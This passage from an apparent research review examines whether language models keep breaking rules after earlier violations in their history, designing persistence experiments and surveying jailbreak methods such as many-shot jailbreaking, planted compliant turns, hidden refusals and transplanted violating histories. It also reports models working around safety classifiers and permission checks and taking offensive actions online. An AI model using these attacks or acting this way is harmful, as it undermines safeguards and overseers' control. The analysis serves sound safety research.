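In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) combine this control with authorship. They asked models to rate the risk or correctness of an action that appeared either in an earlier assistant turn or in a user's message in a new conversation, and they varied whether the model had produced the action. Models tended to rate their own actions more leniently when these appeared in the assistant's turn, and this leniency shrank or vanished for most actions from other sources. Simply telling the model who had written something typically moved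 the average rating by less than half a point out of ten. Rating an action isn't the same as breaking a rule again, but the sauce test can use the same design, with the model's own wording and wording from other sources each appearing in both an assistant turn and a user's message in a new conversation.

### The turns that follow

Every condition should use the same later user messages. If the customer could react to each reply, a leak about miso might prompt a bolder question about tamarind, and part of the effect would come from the customer. Li and colleagues replayed recorded user messages for this reason, and note that their results leave out any adaptation by users. A real attacker would adapt, so a fixed script may understate the danger. The script also has to make sense after every version of the first reply, so the customer can't thank the assistant for revealing the miso.

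Many attack studies can't measure persistence because they stop too early. In *ADVERSA*, Owiredu-Ashley (2026) had an attacking model write up to ten messages to each of three models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, and ended each conversation at the first success. Four of the 15 conversations succeeded, three in the first round and one in the second, but with no later rounds, the study can't show whether those models kept complying. *PsychJail* (2026) continues after a success, but most of its successes came on the first of five turns, and figures pooled over all five combine the initial jailbreak with the model's later responses.

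Persistence needs a stated distance. Let R(h, k) be the share of conversations with first reply h in which the assistant breaks the rule in its k-th reply after that. Then

persistence of genuine violations at k turns = R(genuine, k) − R(neutral, k)

persistence of planted violations at k turns = R(planted, k) − R(neutral, k)

authorship gap at k turns = R(genuine, k) − R(planted, k)

Distances of one, three and ten turns are reasonable to test. One turn shows immediate carry-over, three shows whether it persists after a change of subject, and ten shows whether it lasts through a long chat.

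It is better to test each of the three distances between the planted turn and the test question in a separate copy of the conversation than to ask about a secret on every turn, because each new leak would add a genuine violation to the planted condition. Questions about parking and opening hours can fill the turns in between. The model can answer these itself, as it would in real use, although it may reveal a secret unprompted. Fixed answers prevent that but add more text that the model didn't write.

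At ten turns, the experimenter should also check that the first reply is still in the input. In *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops*, Kaplanski (2026) fed GPT-4o mini its own output for 30 steps and inserted foreign text partway through. The main setup kept only the last 12,000 characters, which usually cut out the insertion before the end. At most about 67% of runs with an insertion finished in a different group of outputs from matching runs without one, but so did 35% of pairs in which neither run had an insertion. Only about 16% of runs with an insertion were still in the group to which it had first moved them. Counting every difference from a single comparison run would have suggested a large and lasting effect, although most of it was temporary or due to chance.

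### A result with 400 items per condition

Suppose 400 restaurants each go through three conditions, and the question about the dipping sauce comes one turn after the first reply. The assistant names tamarind in 16 conversations (4%) after a neutral turn, 184 (46%) after a genuine violation and 124 (31%) after a planted paraphrase. Persistence is therefore 46 − 4 = 42 percentage points for genuine violations and 31 − 4 = 27 points for planted ones, and the authorship gap is 15 points.

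If the two groups of conversations were independent, the 95% margin of error on the gap would be

1.96 × √(0.46 × 0.54 ÷ 400 + 0.31 × 0.69 ÷ 400) ≈ 0.067

or about 7 points, so a gap anywhere from 8 to 22 points would fit the data. With only 50 items per condition the margin would be 19 points, and the same result couldn't rule out a gap of zero. Giving the genuine and planted violations separate neutral controls barely widens the margin, from 6.7 points to 7.2.

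This calculation ignores that the same restaurants appear in both groups. Some will leak and others won't, regardless of what comes first, and a paired analysis removes that variation by comparing each restaurant with itself. The results might break down as follows.

| | Names tamarind after the planted violation | Keeps the secret after the planted violation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Names tamarind after the genuine violation** | 104 | 80 | 184 |
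| **Keeps the secret after the genuine violation** | 20 | 196 | 216 |
| **Total** | 124 | 276 | 400 |

The gap is still (80 − 20) ÷ 400 = 15 points. The 300 restaurants that behaved the same way in both conditions contribute nothing to it, so the evidence is how unevenly the other 100 split. McNemar's test, the standard test for paired yes-or-no outcomes, uses only those 100. In the form given by *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026), the statistic is (|80 − 20| − 1)² ÷ (80 + 20) ≈ 34.8. By chance alone, it would exceed 3.84 only about one time in twenty.

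The margin of error becomes

1.96 × √(80 + 20 − 60² ÷ 400) ÷ 400 ≈ 0.047

or just under 5 points. Without pairing, the experimenter would need about 810 restaurants per condition for the same precision. The advantage depends on how much restaurants differ. If they were all alike, about 194 would split instead of 100, and the margin would go back to 7 points.

The usual approximation to McNemar's test becomes unreliable when few pairs split, so *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing test results, switches to an exact version below 25 such pairs. It also reports a bootstrap interval, which comes from redrawing the items at random thousands of times and recalculating the difference each time. The redrawing has to use whole restaurants, because 400 conversations made by running 40 restaurants ten times each are not 400 independent pieces of evidence.

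### Errors in judging the replies

A text search for "tamarind" will find nearly every violation of the sauce rule. Violations of rules about harmful content are harder to detect, so researchers usually use a judge, which is a language model or trained classifier that labels each reply as a violation or not.

Owiredu-Ashley used the three tested models as judges. Each scored every reply from 1 for a flat refusal to 5 for full compliance, without seeing the rest of the conversation. An attack succeeded if at least two judges gave it 4 or more, and all three did so in each of the four successes. Most disagreements were over whether a refusal deserved a 1 or a 2, which doesn't affect whether an attack counts as a success. In several other rounds, though, one judge's score alone would have led to a different verdict from the panel's. Four clear successes are too few to show that judges can be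 trusted on violations, and each model was also scoring its own replies.

Persistence studies should report judges' agreement on violations separately, because a high overall figure can hide disagreement about them. Larsen had two judges sort about 35,000 replies into refusal, partial help and compliance. They agreed on 89%, but most of the replies were refusals. Of the 3,453 replies that at least one judge called compliance, both did so for only 1,417, or 41%. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared judges with human votes and found that a purpose-built classifier identified 97% of harmful replies, while three general language models identified between 6% and 65%.

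The effect on the authorship gap depends on whether the judge errs equally in both conditions. A judge's sensitivity is the share of real violations it catches, and its specificity is the share of harmless replies it passes. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the correction:

true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If sensitivity were 0.90 and specificity 0.95 in both conditions, the measured gap of 15 points would correspond to a true gap of 15 ÷ (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) ≈ 18 points. Error rates that are the same in both conditions reduce the measured gap but can't produce one if the true rates are equal.

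A judge model can create a false difference between conditions if it makes more errors in one than in the other. Suppose the true violation rate is 46% after both genuine and planted violations, but the judge misses a third of the violations in the planted condition. It will report 46% for genuine turns and 31% for planted ones, a 15-point gap produced entirely by its errors. This could happen if planted turns led the model to reveal secrets in subtler wording. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that correcting both sides with the same error rates can reverse the sign of a difference, and found such a reversal when comparing two models' answers to exam questions. People should therefore label a sample of replies from each condition, without knowing which condition a reply came from, to measure the judge's error rates separately.

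Judging errors do the most damage at the start, when the experimenter picks out rare violations. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which compared judges with 6,642 human labels, warns that false alarms accumulate in attacks that rely on many tries. Suppose the assistant names miso in 1% of replies, and the judge catches all of these but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. About half of the flagged replies are then harmless. In the 400-item example, this would lower the later violation rate in the genuine condition from 46% to 25%, halfway to the neutral rate, and change the authorship gap from 15 points to −6. A person should therefore read every reply that goes into the genuine condition.

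### Measuring what remains after a reset

*Reset Is Not Recovery* (Shnaidman, 2026) uses many of these precautions, with factual questions instead of rules. A user asks a multiple-choice question and then argues for the same wrong answer in three increasingly confident messages. The model answers after each one. The user then tells the model to ignore all this and answer from factual knowledge. Shnaidman takes the probability of the wrong answer after this reset and subtracts its probability when the same question comes with no history. He calls this difference the hysteresis gap, and it is constructed in the same way as persistence.

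The study tested seven open models on each of two sets of 500 questions. It measured the probability of each answer letter directly from the model, so it needed neither a judge nor repeated sampling. On average, the wrong answer had a probability of 10% with no history and 40% after the reset. The gap ranged from −6 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B on one set to 73 for Gemma 2 2B on the other.

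The controls kept the same questions, wrong answers and final reset, and changed only what came before.

| History before the reset | Hysteresis gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The user argues for the wrong answer | 30.3 |
| The user gives neutral reminders to be factual, over the same number of turns | −0.7 |
| The user mentions the wrong answer once, without comment | 16.5 |
| The user mentions it and calls it unsupported or incorrect | 7.2 |
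| The user quotes it as an earlier claim that isn't evidence | 4.6 |

The neutral history rules out conversation length as the cause. The other rows show that exposure to a wrong answer has some effect, but they don't isolate the effect of arguing for it, because the pressure condition also differs in two other ways. The wrong answer came up three times in that condition and once in the others, and it was the only condition in which the model had been answering the question earlier in the conversation.

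In another control, the user argued just as insistently for the correct answer. After the reset, the models gave that answer a probability of 75.5% and the usual wrong answer 5.3%, so insistence by itself doesn't push models into error. The models got only about half the questions right with no history, which suggests that the effect of arguing for the correct answer also persists after a reset.

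A reset, a retraction by the user and a warning in the system message each undid the wrong-answer pressure in only 2 of the 14 pairings, and asking the model to check itself did so in 3. Deleting the history restored normal behavior in all 14. In five pairings with large gaps, Shnaidman removed the three pressure messages one at a time, strongest first. The average gap fell from 46 points to 41, then to 28, and reached zero only when all three were gone. Keeping the history but adding trusted evidence to the final message raised accuracy from 37% to 93%, although that evidence came from the answer key.

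The experiment can't show whose words caused the persistence because, as Shnaidman acknowledges, the history contains both the user's arguments and the model's own answers, in many of which it had given in. To separate them with planted turns, an experimenter could keep the user's three messages and replace the model's answers with ones in which it holds to the truth. If the gap stayed near 30 points, the user's arguments would be enough to explain it. If it fell toward zero, the model's own earlier answers would account for most of the original gap.

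## What models do after compliance has been planted

Most published experiments with planted turns come from research on attacks, where the aim is to get a forbidden answer once. Researchers report an *attack success rate*, the share of test requests where a judge rules that the model gave the forbidden content. This rate doesn't measure persistence, because attack studies seldom include a neutral turn for comparison.

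Most of the numbers come from four attacks from 2024 and 2025: many-shot jailbreaking, the Context Compliance Attack, the Dialogue Injection Attack and Response Attack. Their main experiments score only the next reply and include no conversations in which the model itself had broken the rule, so they can't measure an authorship gap. *Many-Turn Jailbreaking* (2025) tests more than one reply by asking a different forbidden question on every turn. That design would measure persistence if the same questions were also asked after a neutral history.

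### From a few planted exchanges to hundreds

In *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), Anil, Durmus and colleagues put invented exchanges, sometimes hundreds of them, before a harmful request. In each exchange, the assistant complied with a different harmful request. A model trained to follow instructions but not to refuse wrote these exchanges. The last user message only made another request, so any persuasive effect came from the exchanges before it.

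Most of the experiments used Claude 2.0. On requests for violent, deceptive and similar content, the attack failed completely with five exchanges and worked consistently with 256. On yes-or-no questions that test for traits such as psychopathy, about 128 exchanges were enough to make Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B adopt the harmful answers. The growth followed a power law:

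average of −log P(harmful reply) = C × n^(−α) + K

Here n is the number of exchanges and log is the natural logarithm. C reflects how unlikely the harmful reply is at the start, α reflects how quickly further exchanges raise its probability, and K limits how high that probability can go. Suppose, with invented numbers, that C = 10, α = 0.5 and K = 0, and that all requests behave alike. The harmful reply then has a probability of about 0.005% after one exchange, so a test with a single planted violation would again show almost no effect. The probability rises to about 8% after 16 exchanges, 37% after 100 and 54% after 256.

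*Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) found the same law in Llama 3.1 8B. Anil and colleagues also found it on harmless tasks such as trivia and logic questions, and suggest that the attack works through the model's general ability to learn from examples. Both the copying account and the character account can explain this growth, as with the persona experiments.

The researchers then changed the format of a set of examples in which the assistant insults the user. They swapped the user and assistant labels, translated the labels into another language, or replaced them with "Question" and "Answer". These changes shifted C but left α roughly the same, and if anything they made the attack stronger. (With α = 0.5, halving C lets an attacker reach the same probability with a quarter of the exchanges.) If the model complied because it trusted the assistant's label, putting the harmful replies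 under the user's label should have weakened the attack. The test is imperfect, because the model may have worked out from the text which speaker was the assistant. Over many exchanges, its internal representations of unfamiliar labels came to resemble those of the usual ones.

Changing the topic of the examples was more informative. When the final request was for deceptive content, examples about discrimination alone failed, while a mixture from every category except deception worked as well as examples of deception. Results were similar for most of the other categories. If a model continues patterns, it could learn from the narrow examples that the assistant writes discriminatory text, and from the mixed ones that the assistant grants any request. If it infers character, the narrow examples could suggest a bigoted assistant and the mixed ones an assistant without rules. Both accounts therefore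 predict the result, which is evidence only against very literal copying.

A long history may also weaken a model's safety training regardless of its content. In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested contexts of up to 128,000 tokens and found that length was the main factor in whether attacks succeeded. Repeating the same examples, or even inserting random filler text, could get past a model's safeguards. A many-shot experiment therefore needs an equally long control history without violations. Length can't be the whole explanation for Claude 2.0, however, because the examples about discrimination failed where equal numbers of mixed examples succeeded.

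Two studies also planted good behavior. Anil and colleagues put examples of refusals before 205 harmful exchanges, which lowered the attack's success rate only from 61% to 54%. A written warning before and after the prompt lowered it to 2%. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) put one safe exchange at the end of the history, and success fell substantially on both open and commercial models. If every exchange carried equal weight, one safe exchange after many harmful ones would hardly matter, so the most recent turn probably counts for more. The two studies used different models and examples, though, so position may not be the only reason their results differ.

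By 2025, many-shot jailbreaking had become much less effective. In *Response Attack*, Miao, Li and colleagues (2025) ran it as a baseline on HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. It succeeded on an average of 6.7% of requests across eight models, with 3% on GPT-4o and none on GPT-4.1. Anil and colleagues had found it among the strongest attacks on the same benchmark when they tested Claude 2.0. The set-up may explain part of the drop, since Miao and colleagues used only 16 exchanges on two of the models, and researchers have little reason to tune a baseline. Even so, a persistence study on a current model shouldn't assume that the 2024 curves still hold.

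### What a single planted reply adds

Unlike many-shot jailbreaking, the later attacks need only a short history, and the planted reply concerns the same forbidden content as the final request. In the restaurant example, they would test whether an assistant that has hinted at the miso will go on to name it, but they would not ask about the tamarind.

In the Context Compliance Attack of March 2025, the planted message discusses a forbidden subject and offers to say more, and the user accepts. Microsoft tested 18 models on 11 tasks, with five tries at each task, and counted a task as a success if any try worked. Llama 3.1 8B complied on all 11 tasks, OpenAI's o1 on six, and the two Llama 2 models on none. Allowing five tries explains little of this result, because most of the successes came on the first try, but it can inflate a success rate a good deal. A model that complies one time in five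 will comply at least once in five tries 67% of the time.

The lack of a comparison condition is a bigger problem. The tasks included a profane rant about inflation and a description of a fight, which some of the models might have written if a user had asked directly. Deleting the planted message would make a poor control, because the user's last message only accepts an offer, so the deletion would remove the subject of the request along with the precedent. A better control would have the user ask for the same content outright, after a harmless reply of similar length.

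Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogue Injection Attack*, tested ten models on sets of 520, 330 and 100 harmful requests. They fabricated a conversation in which the assistant has made a poor attempt at the task and the user asks for a better one. They used a direct version of the attack and one that disguises the request as a word puzzle. The figures below are for one try at each of the 520 requests, judged by Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier.

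| Model | Direct version | Puzzle version |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 91% | 29% |
| Llama 3 8B | 57% | 60% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 13% | 53% |

Llama 3.1 8B looks immune to planted compliance in one column and highly vulnerable in the other, so results from a single attack are weak evidence of how a model responds to planted turns in general. Results also depend on the judge, since the puzzle version's success rate on GPT-4o was 74% instead of 53% when measured with Llama Guard 3, the next version of the same classifier.

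Meng and colleagues also removed parts of the attack one at a time. On Llama 3 8B, the direct version's success rate fell from 57% to 1% without its invented system message, and to 14% without the planted poor attempt and the request to improve on it. The parts depend on one another, so the planted assistant turn alone cannot account for the 57%. On Gemma 2 9B, the same two removals lowered the success rate only from 91% to 87% and 80%, respectively.

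Response Attack comes closest to isolating the effect of the planted reply. It tones down the harmful request, plants a mildly harmful answer or outline as the assistant's reply, and has the user ask for more. An uncensored model wrote the planted replies, and GPT-4o scored the results from 1 to 5, with only a 5 counting as a success. The test apparently used 200 requests, since nearly all the success rates are multiples of half a percentage point.

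The headline success rates, averaged over eight models, were 94.8% with a planted answer and 89.1% with a planted outline, allowing up to three different planted conversations per request. With one conversation per request, the rates were 78.7% and 73.3%. The November 2026 revision of the paper includes a warning against converting one kind of rate into the other, because the tries may not be independent. They probably aren't independent, since three independent tries with a 79% success rate would produce at least one success 99% of the time, not 94.8%. The lower figure suggests that models repeatedly refuse some requests.

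The researchers changed the attack in several ways, always with one conversation per request.

| History given to the model | Average success |
|---|---|
| Toned-down request, planted answer, follow-up from the user | 78.7% |
| The same planted answer and follow-up, with no request before them | 75.6% |
| The full conversation in a single user message, without role labels | 74.8% |
| A planted answer to the original request, with the request left out | 60.6% |
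| Original request, planted answer, follow-up from the user | 57.2% |
| Toned-down request alone | 48.5% |
| Toned-down request, bare agreement in place of the answer, follow-up | 40.5% |

The toned-down request alone succeeds 48.5% of the time, nearly two-thirds of the full attack's success rate. The remaining 30 points may overstate or understate the planted reply's effect, because Miao and colleagues also removed the user's follow-up. The follow-up could itself push models toward compliance, or make some more likely to refuse. Keeping it after a harmless planted answer would have settled this.

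The researchers conclude that the planted context contributes most to the attack's success, because the original request with a planted answer succeeds more often (57.2%) than the toned-down request alone (48.5%). That difference holds for six of the eight models but not for the two from OpenAI. On GPT-4.1, the toned-down request alone succeeded 51% of the time, and the original request with a planted answer only 20%. The experiment also didn't test the original request with nothing planted, so it can't show how much of GPT-4.1's 20% is due to the planted answer.

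### Success rates and the four explanations

A success rate of 79% fits all four explanations of persistence. A model with no persistence could also produce it if the request were worded persuasively enough. The variations are more useful because the explanations predict different results for some of them.

Removing the role labels by merging the whole conversation into one user message lowered Response Attack's success rate by only four percentage points on average. This fits the copying explanation, which predicts little change, better than the explanation that models trust text labelled as the assistant's, which predicts a clear fall. But the merged text still contained a passage that reads like an assistant's answer, and the earlier experiments on forged reasoning suggest that models can rely on style when the label is wrong. Misplaced trust could therefore still explain the result if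 models trust text that sounds like an assistant. The effect also varied between models. Success fell from 69% to 56% on Llama 3 8B, more than chance would easily produce with 200 requests, but barely changed on GPT-4.1, so labels may matter to some models and not to others.

If the consistency account is right, an assistant should be less likely to refuse after a planted agreement. In Response Attack, planting only an agreement gave a success rate of 40.5%, lower than planting nothing. This appears to count against the account, but the wording of the user's follow-up may explain the low rate. The follow-up was written for a conversation that already contained an answer, so it asked for alternatives to an answer that had never been given.

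The Dialogue Injection Attack includes two invented exchanges in which the assistant promises never to refuse. Meng and colleagues tested both versions of the attack on three models with these exchanges removed. On Llama 3 8B, the direct version's success rate fell from 57% to 37%. In the other five cases, the rate changed by less than three percentage points. A general promise can evidently matter, but it usually added little to an attack that already had an invented system message ordering the model to comply.

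Planted answers to the toned-down request worked better than planted answers to the original one, by 75.6% to 60.6%, when neither history included the request itself. On GPT-4.1 the gap was 82% to 50.5%. A moderation tool rated the milder answers as less toxic. Their greater success is a problem for a simple character account, which predicts that a more flagrant violation should be stronger evidence of a rule-breaking assistant. The account can explain the result if blatant text looks inserted. A simpler explanation could also fit, that overtly harmful words anywhere in the conversation make a model more likely to refuse. The follow-up messages also differed between the two conditions, so the planted answer may not be responsible for the whole gap.

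GPT-4o's replies shared limited wording with the planted answers. On BLEU, which measures shared word sequences on a scale from 0 to 1, they scored 0.32 for single words and 0.11 for sequences of up to four words. In the conference version of the paper, Miao, Li and colleagues (2026) took such scores to show that the attack draws out new harmful content. The later revision says only that the wording differs. The scores support only this weaker claim, because they rule out verbatim repetition but not the continuation of a more general pattern. The follow-up also asked for something different from the planted answer, so a model that simply did as the user said would produce low overlap too.

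### Agents with a record of misconduct

Agents run commands and use tools, so their histories contain actions as well as words. A tester can give an agent a history in which it has already done something forbidden and see whether it continues. As in chat, this is useful because models rarely misbehave on their own. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that monitoring of internal use found Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, and launching other agents with permission checks disabled. These cases made up fewer than 0.01% of the monitored completions. At that rate, collecting 400 genuine violations would take more than four million completions.

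According to the same card, Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Claude Opus 5 on overall misaligned behavior in an automated audit, but better than Mythos 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. An overall score can't show whether one violation made the next more likely.

In the June 2026 card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported that the model was slightly more susceptible to prefills than Sonnet 4.6, although it resisted misuse better and showed less risky behavior on its own initiative. Anthropic uses "prefill" for both planted past turns and unfinished replies, so the regression may not apply equally to both. Sonnet 5 also remarked much more often than earlier models that it might be in a test. Anthropic has seen only modest effects of this on behavior, but a low rate of continued misconduct in a test could still be partly due to the model recognizing the test.

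Transcripts of real incidents can supply genuine violations, which are otherwise scarce. Anthropic reran a transcript from a cybersecurity exercise in which Claude Mythos 5 had taken offensive actions on the real internet. The model's reasoning had repeatedly described the setting as a simulation, despite clear evidence to the contrary. Anthropic edited the transcript to make it clearer that the setting was real and ran the model again. Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm but still took offensive actions.

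This is closer to a genuine-turn condition than anything in the attack studies, because it starts from the model's own run. It shows that the offensive actions didn't depend on weak evidence about the setting, but not whether earlier offensive actions caused the later ones, because the comparison varied how real the setting looked and not what the model had already done. The model also had a reason to continue in every version, since the exercise was unfinished. To measure persistence, Anthropic would need a history that reaches the same stage of the exercise without any offensive action.

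Unlike chat tests, agent tests have to account for the traces that actions leave. Suppose an agent manages the restaurant's website under a rule against deleting customer reviews, and its planted history shows it deleting two bad ones. If those reviews are still on the site, the agent can discover that the history is false. If the tester removes them to match, their absence may affect what the agent does next, for instance by suggesting that the restaurant tolerates such deletions. To separate this effect from the effect of a history in which the agent broke the rule, the tester can run a version in which the same reviews are missing but the history shows the manager deleting them. In another version, all the reviews are present and the history shows the agent only updating the opening hours.

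The last instruction should be equally neutral in every version. "Finish tidying up the reviews page" invites more deletions after the planted history, while "add this week's menu" leaves the agent to decide whether to touch the reviews. The tester should also record whether the agent deletes another review, stops without saying anything, restores the missing reviews, or tells the manager, because a single success rate would count the last three as the same.

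A well-trained model may rarely continue planted misconduct, which makes small tests hard to interpret. If an agent goes on to delete reviews in 5 of 100 runs after a planted deletion and in 1 of 100 after a neutral history, the difference is 4 percentage points, with a margin of error of nearly 5. Even 0 in 100 is compatible with a true rate of about 3%, which would matter a great deal for an agent that performs thousands of tasks a day.

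## What changes when a model's own replies are edited or replaced

Other researchers start with a model's real replies instead of inventing a violation. They blank out the replies, reword them or move them into another model's history. This work comes closer to comparing genuine turns with planted ones, although some of it concerns ordinary mistakes rather than rule violations.

### Blanking out earlier replies on ordinary tasks

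Li and colleagues, whose edited conversations supplied several of the controls described earlier, studied why models do worse when a user gives them a task in parts. They tested five models on 627 tasks, such as writing code or database queries. Each task had one version in which the user stated everything in a single message and another in which the user revealed it over several turns, with the model replying to each. All five models scored 14 to 22 points lower out of 100 when the task was spread over several turns.

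One possible cause is that the model guesses before it has all the information, and the guess stays in the history. Li and colleagues replaced every model reply before the last with the word "Acknowledged", left the user's messages unchanged, and had the model write its final answer again. They call this *neutralization*. Across 2,973 conversations, it raised the average score from 55.0 to 57.7.

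That small average combines large gains and large losses. Blanking out a reply removes its mistakes, but also anything useful in it. Scores rose by 22 points on tasks that required the model to call software functions, but fell by 13 on coding, perhaps because later requests built on earlier drafts. On tasks with a right or wrong outcome, 51% of the failures became successes and 15% of the successes became failures.

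To find out which replies made the final answer worse, the researchers used a procedure they call *Turn Surgery*. They picked 237 conversations in which a model had done clearly worse than it did with the whole task in one message. For each conversation, they replaced one earlier reply at a time with "Acknowledged", resent the recorded user messages that came after it, and had the model answer them again. In 63.7% of the conversations, at least one edit led to a better final answer. In an average conversation, 32% of the edits helped, 11% hurt, and the rest made no difference.

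The 63.7% overstates the effect of editing because it is based on comparing each edited run with a recorded failure. Models' answers vary from run to run, even at the setting meant to prevent this. When Li and colleagues repeated 60 of the strongest edits twice more, only 43 had the same kind of effect all three times. Rerunning a failed conversation will therefore sometimes fix it without any edit, and each conversation had about six chances. If a rerun fixed a failure one time in ten, six independent reruns would fix at least one in 47% of conversations.

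The unedited reruns described earlier control for this. The researchers kept the original reply, had the model regenerate everything after it, and compared the result with a fresh run with the reply replaced. They tested 219 edits in 40 conversations with one model, Qwen3-14B. The edited run did better in 57 cases, worse in 35, and the same in 127. The average gain was 8.5 points, so editing itself has an effect, at least on this model.

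Neutralizing all the earlier replies in the same 40 conversations raised scores by 36 points over an unedited rerun. A single edit probably does less because the other mistaken replies stay in place and the model can make the same premature guess again in the replies it writes after the edit.

### Whose words are in the history

Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) used real chat logs in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* because users rarely split one problem into fragments. Four models answered users' messages with either the full history or a reduced one, and GPT-5 judged which answer was better. Replacing each earlier assistant reply with a one-sentence summary often produced better answers than keeping the full text. Keeping only the last exchange often worked about as well as keeping everything, partly because 36.4% of the users' later messages needed no history.

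In one conversation, the user asked for code that used a technique called UMAP and later wanted t-SNE, another technique, instead. With its UMAP code still in the history, the model carried over a distance setting that didn't belong in the new version, which introduced a bug. Without that code, it wrote the new version correctly. The model seems to have simply copied the setting, since nobody had asked it to stand by that choice and the setting had nothing to do with the assistant's character.

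The main experiments used logged replies that the tested models had not written, so these were planted turns by the definition used here. Replacing them with a placeholder made the answers modestly worse. Huang and colleagues also tested histories containing the model's own replies, and replacing those with the placeholder often made little difference. Taken at face value, this means that models benefit less from their own earlier replies than from replies they did not write.

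There are simpler explanations. The stored replies may have been better than what the tested models wrote, especially the smallest, which has only 4 billion parameters. The users had also written their follow-ups in response to the stored replies. One user complained about a reference by writing "The second one is not working", which makes no sense after a different list of references. Swapping in the model's own replies therefore changes both who wrote the replies and how well they fit the users' follow-ups.

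### Taking refusals and warnings out of the record

Editing can also remove a model's refusals. *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called STAR, in which a second model writes the user's side of a conversation over up to seven turns. GPT-4o scores each reply from 1 for a refusal to 5 for full compliance. When a reply scores 1 or 2, the software puts a harmless substitute in the history, so the refusal never appears in the target model's input. In the restaurant example, the assistant might say that it can't discuss the recipe, but the history would show it chatting about how long the sauce simmers.

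STAR obtained full compliance on between 74% and 96% of requests in its main test, depending on the model. To find out what the history contributed, the researchers removed parts of the method on Llama 3 8B, where the full version succeeded 94% of the time. Removing the history had the largest effect, lowering the success rate by 25.5% to about 70%, so most of the attack's success doesn't depend on any carry-over. Removing the history also removes the user's earlier messages, so even this drop isn't entirely due to the model's own replies.

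The effect of hiding refusals is harder to isolate. In the closest test, the researchers switched off the feature that retries a turn when the model becomes less compliant. Refusals then stayed in the history, and the attack's success rate fell by 19.7%. But the attack also lost its extra attempts, which would have lowered the rate on its own. A cleaner test would keep the retries and leave the original refusals in the history.

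In another experiment, Li, Zhang and colleagues kept the final request the same and changed only the conversation before it. Inserting a refusal that the model never gave made it less likely to comply, especially when the refusal came late or replaced the opening scene. The effect of a late refusal fits the finding that one safe exchange at the end of a many-shot prompt can do a lot to counter the attack. These results are evidence that fabricated good behavior also carries over. However, the test needed a control with a harmless sentence inserted in the same places, because any interruption might weaken an attack that depends on a continuous story.

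Shuffling the earlier scenes also lowered compliance substantially, though their content stayed the same. This is hard to explain with the simplest Bayesian account, in which only the amount of evidence matters. The formula that Bigelow and colleagues fitted to long runs of examples includes the number of examples but not their order. A more flexible version could account for order, since how much evidence a reply provides depends on what prompted it. Shuffling also makes the story incoherent, and the final request may no longer follow from the scene before it.

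The researchers also measured a pattern of internal activity associated with refusing. At the model's last layer, its strength was 2.35 for the original request, 0.13 after the first turn of the attack, 0.08 after the second and about −0.01 after the third. They attributed this steady fall to the model's growing record of compliance. But about 94% of the fall had happened by the end of the first turn, when that record had barely begun. The first turn also introduced a fictional role and a milder wording of the request, which are more likely to have caused most of the fall.

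Tang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-turn Jailbreaking via Global Refinement and Active Fabrication*, edited the replies in which the target model had complied. They used a second model to remove the safety warnings from each reply and smooth the remaining text. They also dropped exchanges in which the target kept refusing. The edited replies are planted turns because the target did not make the changes, so this is one of the few experiments that compare planted replies with the genuine ones they came from.

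On 50 harmful requests, the attack's average success rate across six models was 58% with the original replies and 64% with the edited history. When the attack also adapted the user's messages as it went along, the rates were 76% and 81%. The effect of editing ranged from a gain of 14 points on Llama 3.1 8B to a loss of two points on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

In the first comparison, planted turns worked better than genuine ones by 6 points, but this gap doesn't measure authorship alone, because removing a warning changes what the assistant said as well as who wrote it. A reply that only gives away the recipe is a fuller violation than one that adds a reminder about trade secrets. The edited histories also contained fewer refusals. The researchers could have separated authorship from content by rewording the replies while keeping both the warnings and the refused exchanges.

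The sample is also small. Treating the 300 runs in each condition as independent gives a margin of error of about 8 points, which is larger than the average gain. The same requests appeared in both conditions, so a paired analysis could narrow the margin.

### Moving one model's violations into another's history

In *CHASE* (AAAI 2026), Hao, Li and colleagues take real violations from one model and put them in another model's history. They first hold a four-exchange conversation with Qwen1.5-72B, which they found easy to jailbreak. If it gives harmful answers, they copy the whole conversation into the target model's history and send a final message asking for more detail. They argue that the target treats the answers as its own and complies to stay consistent with them.

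The violations are planted in the target's dialogue history, but they read somewhat like genuine ones. A chat model wrote them in answer to the preceding questions, so they fit their context better than a reply that an experimenter inserts after an unrelated question.

The researchers also took dialogue histories from two other attacks. DRA puts the whole attack in one message, while CFA spreads the request over several turns. The table lists success rates on 520 harmful requests for four of the seven target models.

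| Source of the history | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHASE's own conversations | 98.3% | 95.2% | 85.8% | 81.0% |
| CFA | 61.3% | 60.8% | 40.2% | 30.4% |
| DRA | 21.7% | 21.9% | 18.5% | 17.9% |
| No history, plain request | 0.8% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

The first three rows differ even though all three kinds of history show the assistant giving harmful answers under its own label. This suggests that the label alone doesn't make a model trust those answers, and that earlier violations don't all create the same pressure to stay consistent. Hao and colleagues examined the outputs and concluded that the histories from DRA and CFA were too obviously harmful. Response Attack also found that milder planted answers worked better than blatant ones. An experimenter who plants a blatantly harmful reply could therefore find little persistence and wrongly conclude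 that planted turns have no effect.

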